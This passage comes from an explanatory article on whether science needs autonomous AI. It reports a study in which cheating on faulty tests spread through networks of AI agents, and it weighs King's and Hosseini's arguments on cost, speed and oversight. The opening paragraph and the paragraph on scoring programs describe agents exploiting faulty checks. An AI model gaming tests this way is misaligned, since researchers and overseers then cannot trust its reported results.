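The results may not carry over to laboratory science. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80 per cent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

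### Does science need autonomous AI?

King believes autonomous systems are worth the effort of overseeing them. He argues that science must become much more productive to deal with problems such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to make it so. He expects AI to make science cheaper and more reproducible, and to allow thousands of AI scientists to work together on one problem. He accepts that it could also automate error and concentrate scientific power.

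Hosseini (2026) argues in *Does science need autonomous AI?* that it does not. Claims about lower costs, Hosseini writes, tend to leave out the expense of supervising the systems and redoing faulty work, and claims about speed leave out the large amount of poor output that people must sort through. On climate change, Hosseini argues, we already know enough to act but lack the policies. Hosseini would have AI verify and strengthen what humans produce, rather than have humans verify what machines produce.

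The AES result supports Hosseini's point about cost, because checking it took far more human time than finding it. The climate example is less persuasive as a general argument, since better policy will not produce a new antibiotic. King's claim that there is only one feasible way is also stronger than the record supports. None of the cases compares AI with spending the same money on more scientists.

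King gives another reason for optimism: experiments may be noisy or hard to interpret, but nature does not deliberately mislead scientists. This is true of yeast and crystals, but it is less reassuring when the evidence comes from a scoring program that an agent can exploit, or from teammates that have already exploited it.

The HAWK result is consistent with what both sides hope for. People designed HAWK, and Claude found a flaw that human reviewers had missed, which is the kind of help Hosseini wants. But Claude could find it only because Anthropic let it work for 60 hours with very little direction.
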